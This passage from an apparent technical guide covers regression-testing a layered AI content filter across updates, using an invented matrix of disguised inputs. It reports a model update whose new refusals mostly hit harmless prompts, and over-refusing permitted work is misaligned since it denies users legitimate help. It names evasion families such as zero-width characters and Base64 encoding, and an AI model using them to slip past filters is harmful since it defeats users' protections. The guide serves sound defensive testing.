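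No signal was best for every task or every update. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, the task most like a filter's verdict. On a large exam benchmark, among questions the old model had answered correctly, it ranked a broken item above an unbroken one 82 to 85 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Across all questions, the figure fell to between 59 and 63 per cent. The signals that compared versions helped more often with code and harder mathematics, and combining them rarely improved on the best one.

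These signals can't shorten a run of the matrix. The tester has to run the new model on a variant to measure its confidence, and because the variant is already labelled, that run also shows whether the verdict is right. The signals might be more useful for live messages, which have no labels. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of items back to the old model. In three examples that used signals comparing versions, this changed accuracy by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points, but they had chosen the signals after seeing the results.

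Rechecking only the variants whose scores are close to the threshold would also be risky. Ma and colleagues ran their models 20 times on the same texts and found that 63.8 per cent of the regressions involved texts on which the model had given the same answer every time.

### How common negative flips are

The negative flip rate measures how often the new version gets an item wrong that the old version got right. Sheng and Lu divide the number of these flips by the number of items the old version got right, while Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, divide it by the total number of items tested.

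Echterhoff and colleagues studied four updates of models from 2023 and earlier, retraining each new version for the same task as the old one. The last column of this table converts their results on a multiple-choice language test to the other denominator:

| Update | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flips, share of all items | Flips, share of items right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14.1% |
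| Vicuna 1.3 to Vicuna 1.5 | 72.2% | 71.5% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | 32.4% | 69.8% | 2.5% | 7.6% |

The update from Phi 1 has the lowest rate by one measure but not by the other, because Phi 1 got so few items right that few could flip to wrong. A report should therefore give the count of flips and both totals.

Llama 2 was only 0.2 points more accurate than Llama 1 on this test, but a tenth of the answers changed from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. Across the multiple-choice and mathematics tests, flips made up 2 to 12 per cent of all items and were more common when overall accuracy changed little. The rate for summaries was 33 to 55 per cent, but any drop in a similarity score counted as a flip in that case. Sheng and Lu's rates for newer models range from 2.6 to 55.2 per cent of the items the old model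 got right.

MUSCLE is also the name of a training method for reducing flips. When the model in training predicts the wrong next token, the method pulls it towards the old model's prediction, and otherwise towards the new model's. For the Llama update in the table, this cut flips by 40 per cent and raised accuracy to 79.5 per cent. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, flips increased slightly. Operators who retrain their own classifiers could try the method, though Echterhoff and colleagues didn't test it on content filters.

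Evidence from altered text is closer to what an evasion matrix measures. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that runs two versions of a text classifier on the same altered inputs. The paper reports tests on three updates to small classifiers: retraining, distillation (training a smaller model to copy a larger one) and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits). The tool flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, all in tests of surface changes such as extra spaces, capital letters and typing errors. Distillation caused the most regressions, and quantisation caused only one.

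In one case, retraining raised accuracy on unaltered text from 46.5 to 72.6 per cent. Hossain and colleagues then compared the two versions on the 7,513 examples that both had labelled correctly without alteration. After the tool inserted spaces, the old version still labelled 69.1 per cent of them correctly, and the new one 44.7 per cent. Like the plain controls in a matrix, this restriction separates failures caused by the alteration from failures on the plain text.

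Some overall rates stay fairly steady. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour varies less within a family of models than between families. On one test, the refusal rate rose only from 6.6 per cent for Llama 2 to 8.6 per cent for Llama 3.1. But many individual results can change while the overall rate stays steady, as the Llama row in the table shows.

### Twelve more catches and 20 new misses

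Suppose the operator of the invented filter releases a new version with a rewritten normaliser and a retrained classifier, then re-runs the 400 variants made from 20 seeds. The old version caught 328 and the new one catches 340:

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version caught | 308 | 20 | 328 |
| Old version missed | 32 | 40 | 72 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

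The miss rate has fallen from 18 to 15 per cent, but there are 20 negative flips. That is 6.1 per cent of the 328 variants caught before, and 5.0 per cent of all 400 variants.

The results by family show what happened:

| Variant family (80 variants each) | Old version catches | New version catches | Newly caught | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph | 74 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero-width character | 80 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
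| Combining character | 78 | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Compatibility form | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoding | 16 | 48 | 32 | 0 |

The new normaliser decodes Base64 and hexadecimal, which accounts for the 32 new catches, but it no longer deletes one zero-width character. One change inserts that character into each of the 20 seeds, so the keyword list misses all 20 variants, and the retrained classifier misses them too. Someone who noticed this could use the character to disguise any word on the list.

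### Testing the difference

McNemar's test checks whether a difference between two versions on the same items could be due to chance. It uses only the items whose result changed. As *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains, items that both versions get right or both get wrong are uninformative about which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 52 changed variants would be as likely to be a new catch as a new miss, like 52 tosses of a fair coin. *LLMAdBench* (2026) gives the usual formula, which includes a small correction for treating whole counts as a smooth curve. With *g* for gains and *l* for losses:

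χ² = (|*g* − *l*| − 1)² / (*g* + *l*) = (|32 − 20| − 1)² / 52 ≈ 2.33

If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13 per cent of the time (*p* ≈ 0.13), so the net gain of 12 is weak evidence of an improvement. The split would have to be at least 34 to 18 to reach the customary 5 per cent level. When fewer than 25 results have changed, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) calculates the exact coin-toss probability instead.

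Testing both versions on the same items also reduces the number of items needed. Across 40 pairs of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a formula for separate samples typically gave about twice as many items as McNemar's test needed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) estimates that a comparison on 400 items needs roughly 40 to 50 changed results to reach significance. The invented run has 52 changed results but does not reach significance because the gains and losses are too evenly matched.

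A high *p*-value doesn't mean the update is safe. With 200 gains and 200 losses, the test would find no difference between the versions, even though the result for every variant had changed. The 20 new misses in the example are real and have a known cause, whatever the *p*-value. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) similarly warns in its list of terms that a non-significant result is not a claim that two systems are equivalent.

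McNemar's test also assumes that the changed results are independent, but results for variants that share a seed or a change are not. *DreamBench-SWE* handles related results by subtracting losses from gains within each group and adding up the differences. To see how unusual the total is, the tester can randomly keep or reverse the sign of each group's difference, repeat this many times, and count how often the new total is at least as far from zero as the original.

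The choice of group matters a great deal. Suppose the 32 new catches come from the same 16 seeds, each in Base64 and in hexadecimal:

| Unit | Differences between gains and losses | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | 32 gains and 20 losses | 0.13 |
| Seed | +1 for 16 seeds, −1 for 4 seeds | 0.01 |
| Change | +16, +16 and −20 | 1 |

When grouped by seed, the result suggests that new seeds put through the same 20 changes would probably also show a net gain. Grouping it by change gives no reason to expect a net gain with other kinds of disguise, so the last row matters more to an operator worried about new disguises.

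In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) show how related results can inflate a count. They sent 141 prompts about protein research to three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, five times each. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, three replies changed from answers to refusals and three changed from refusals to answers. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 112 replies became refusals and one refusal became an answer, which gives a McNemar statistic of 107. But the new refusals came from only 23 prompts. The conclusion that version 4.7 refuses more still holds, because all 23 prompts moved in the same direction, and 23 fair coins would all land the same way less than once in four million attempts.

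Most of those changes were also false alarms. Of the 23 prompts, 21 were in the harmless group, where the refusal rate rose from 33.3 to 76.6 per cent. All three versions refused every prompt in the highest-risk group. The count of negative flips therefore has to include the matrix's benign twins.

### What each change requires

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of regression tests automatically whenever the model, its instructions or the documents it draws on change significantly. A layered filter has more parts than that, and some changes need less work than others:

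| What changed | What to re-run | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Keyword list and whole filter | Add seeds, controls and twins for new terms |
| Unicode library | Normaliser, every layer that receives its output, and whole filter | Recompute stored skeletons, and add rows for new characters |
| Tokeniser | The layer that uses it, and whole filter | Compare token counts and check long messages for truncation |
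| Classifier weights | Classifier on every row, and whole filter | Set the threshold again on ordinary harmless messages first |
| Threshold | Nothing, if the scores are stored | Recalculate the verdicts from the scores |
| Hosted judge's version or instructions | Judge on every row, several times, and whole filter | Record both versions with the results |
| Main model | Output check and whole filter | Retry the variants that the old model couldn't read |
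| Order of layers | Every layer whose input changes, and whole filter | Compare the text each layer receives before and after |

Fixing the surrounding code can change results even if the model stays the same. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a fix to how a test program padded the input for a video model. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, but 5 of the 506 tests got worse and 6 got better.

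The cause of a flip is easier to find if each release changes only one layer. Otherwise the tester has to rely on the normalised text stored for each row. In the invented example, that text still contains the zero-width character, which suggests that the normaliser caused the flip.

### Pinned versions and stored baselines

Suppliers of hosted models often offer a general name, which moves to newer versions over time, and dated names, which each stay with one version. An operator should use a dated name, which is called pinning, and run the matrix on the next version before switching to it. Pinning only postpones the change. By late 2023, OpenAI had scheduled four of the five models in the toxicity study for retirement in 2024. If a supplier offers only a general name, the operator needs to run part of the matrix on a regular schedule, because the model may change without an announcement.

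Updates can make a hosted model stricter or more lenient. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than its predecessor, but *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that the updated GPT and Claude models it tested gave far fewer standard refusals than the older ones. A service that uses such a model as a judge could therefore have more false alarms after one update and more misses after another.

Hossain and colleagues' tool protects its stored test inputs with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. When the operator accepts a new version, that version's results become the next baseline.

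A baseline that moves with every release can hide a slow decline. If the rules allow three new misses per release, ten releases could add 30 without breaking them. The operator should also compare each version with an older, fixed baseline, such as the results from a year earlier.

Missing results can distort the comparison. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes an automated process that proposes changes to the safeguards around a language model and accepts only those that pass a test. The process rejected one change because a platform error had removed a row, which made the rate of unsafe results appear to rise from one in 90 to one in 89. The developers then changed the test to compare only items that both versions had scored, and the change passed. That rule needs a limit on missing rows. Otherwise, a version that crashed on every homoglyph variant would have no recorded homoglyph misses.

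### Verdicts that vary between runs

Since a language-model judge's verdicts vary between runs, some negative flips will be noise. If both versions catch a variant 90 per cent of the time, and each is run once, the old version will catch it and the new one will miss it in 9 per cent of comparisons (0.9 × 0.1). Running the old version twice on the whole matrix shows how many flips occur without an update.

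Taking the majority of five runs reduces that 9 per cent to under 1 per cent. But a majority verdict would hide a fall from five catches in five runs to three, so the record should store the number of catches.

*Beyond the Mean* (2026) borrows a measure from clinical psychology, the Reliable Change Index, to separate real changes from noise on single items. It divides the change by the standard error of the difference, and a result beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as reliable. For a variant with *k* runs of each version and an average catch rate *p* across both, a rough version is

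index = (new catch rate − old catch rate) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*)

If the catch rate falls from 100 to 60 per cent, the index is about −1.6 with five runs of each version and −3.2 with 20, so five runs are too few to confirm even a drop of that size. With this cut-off, up to about 20 of 400 unchanged variants could also look changed by chance.

Running all 840 rows 20 times with a slow judge would take a long time. The tester can instead run each row a few times, then repeat only the rows that seem to have changed. The extra runs should cover both versions, and the final comparison should use only those runs. Otherwise, a row that the old version happened to catch in the first few runs would look like a regression.

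### A full run or a quick subset

Engineers may want a result within minutes of each small change. Hossain and colleagues' tool has a quick setting for this, which tests a few examples of each kind of alteration, and a full setting for releases.

For a quick run of 40 of the invented matrix's 400 variants, the tester should choose two seeds for each of the 20 changes. Two of the variants will then contain the zero-width character, and the new version misses both. Picking the 40 at random would be worse, with about a 12 per cent chance of including none of the 20 new misses. The tester should change the seeds between runs, since a fault may affect only some of them. Each quick run also needs the plain controls and a few benign twins.

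*RiskBlend* (2026) instead ranks test inputs by how likely an update is to affect them. Its experiments used decision trees and other small conventional classifiers, so it's unclear whether the ranking would work for a text filter, and Sheng and Lu's results are a reason for caution.

Running a quick subset of the matrix can block a bad change early, but a release should wait for the full run. For a keyword list or a small classifier, the full matrix is probably fast enough to run after every update.

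### Limits that block a release

The operator should set its limits before looking at the results. The table applies some invented limits to the new version:

| Check | Limit | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain controls | No misses | 0 of 20 missed | Pass |
| Newly missed variants in any family | At most 4 of 80 | 20 of 80 with zero-width characters | Block |
| Miss rate of the whole filter | No higher than before | 15%, down from 18% | Pass |
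| Benign twins wrongly blocked | At most 4 more than before | 29, up from 26 | Pass |

The new version passes the overall limits but fails on one family, so the operator holds it back. After an engineer adds the missing zero-width character to the normaliser, the filter should catch 360 variants. The operator then reruns the whole matrix because the fix could have side effects.

Limits for single cells can be looser. If the keyword list starts to miss a variant that the classifier still catches, users are still protected, but by one layer instead of two, so a warning may be enough. Hossain and colleagues' tool similarly blocks a release for some regressions and only warns about others. Of the 16 regressions it flagged, 11 were blocking.

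Strict limits that hold back an update also delay its improvements. In the meantime, the operator in the example could run both versions and block a message if either flags it. This would catch the same 360 variants, but it would produce the false alarms of both versions and require more computing.

### Adding new failures

When a user or tester finds a disguise that gets past the filter, the team should add it to the matrix as a permanent row. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* also includes previously observed failures in its fixed set. The team should apply the new disguise to every seed and to the benign twins, since testing a single string would show only whether the filter recognises that string. Some of the new rows should come from reserved seeds, which developers don't see.

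Adding rows to the matrix makes it harder to compare a new version of the filter with an old one. If the old version caught 328 of 400 variants and the new one catches 350 of 420, their catch rates aren't comparable until the old version has also been run on the 20 added variants.

Rows that come from past failures also favour the new version. The old version missed them by definition, so in the first comparison their results can only stay the same or improve. The operator should report these rows separately and leave them out of the overall miss rate. In later releases, the operator can still block an update for any new miss on these rows.

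### What zero misses can establish

After a repair, a tester may run 20 new variants and find no misses. The formula applied earlier to ActiveCampaign's matching verdicts gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the true miss rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If the true miss rate were 14 per cent, the filter would catch all 20 independent variants only about 5 per cent of the time. The tester would need 59 variants without a miss to bring the upper bound on that rate below 5 per cent.

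Correlated tests give weaker evidence than independent ones. In *RefusalBench*, seven models each refused in all 75 trials of requests that any well-behaved model should refuse. The trials consisted of 15 prompts sent five times each. If all 75 were independent, the upper bound on a model's failure rate would be 3.9 per cent, but if the five replies to a prompt always agree, it is 18 per cent.

The bound also applies to the average miss rate over variants like the ones tested. A persistent user can try different spellings until one gets past the filter and then use only that one, so even a low average miss rate may give little protection.
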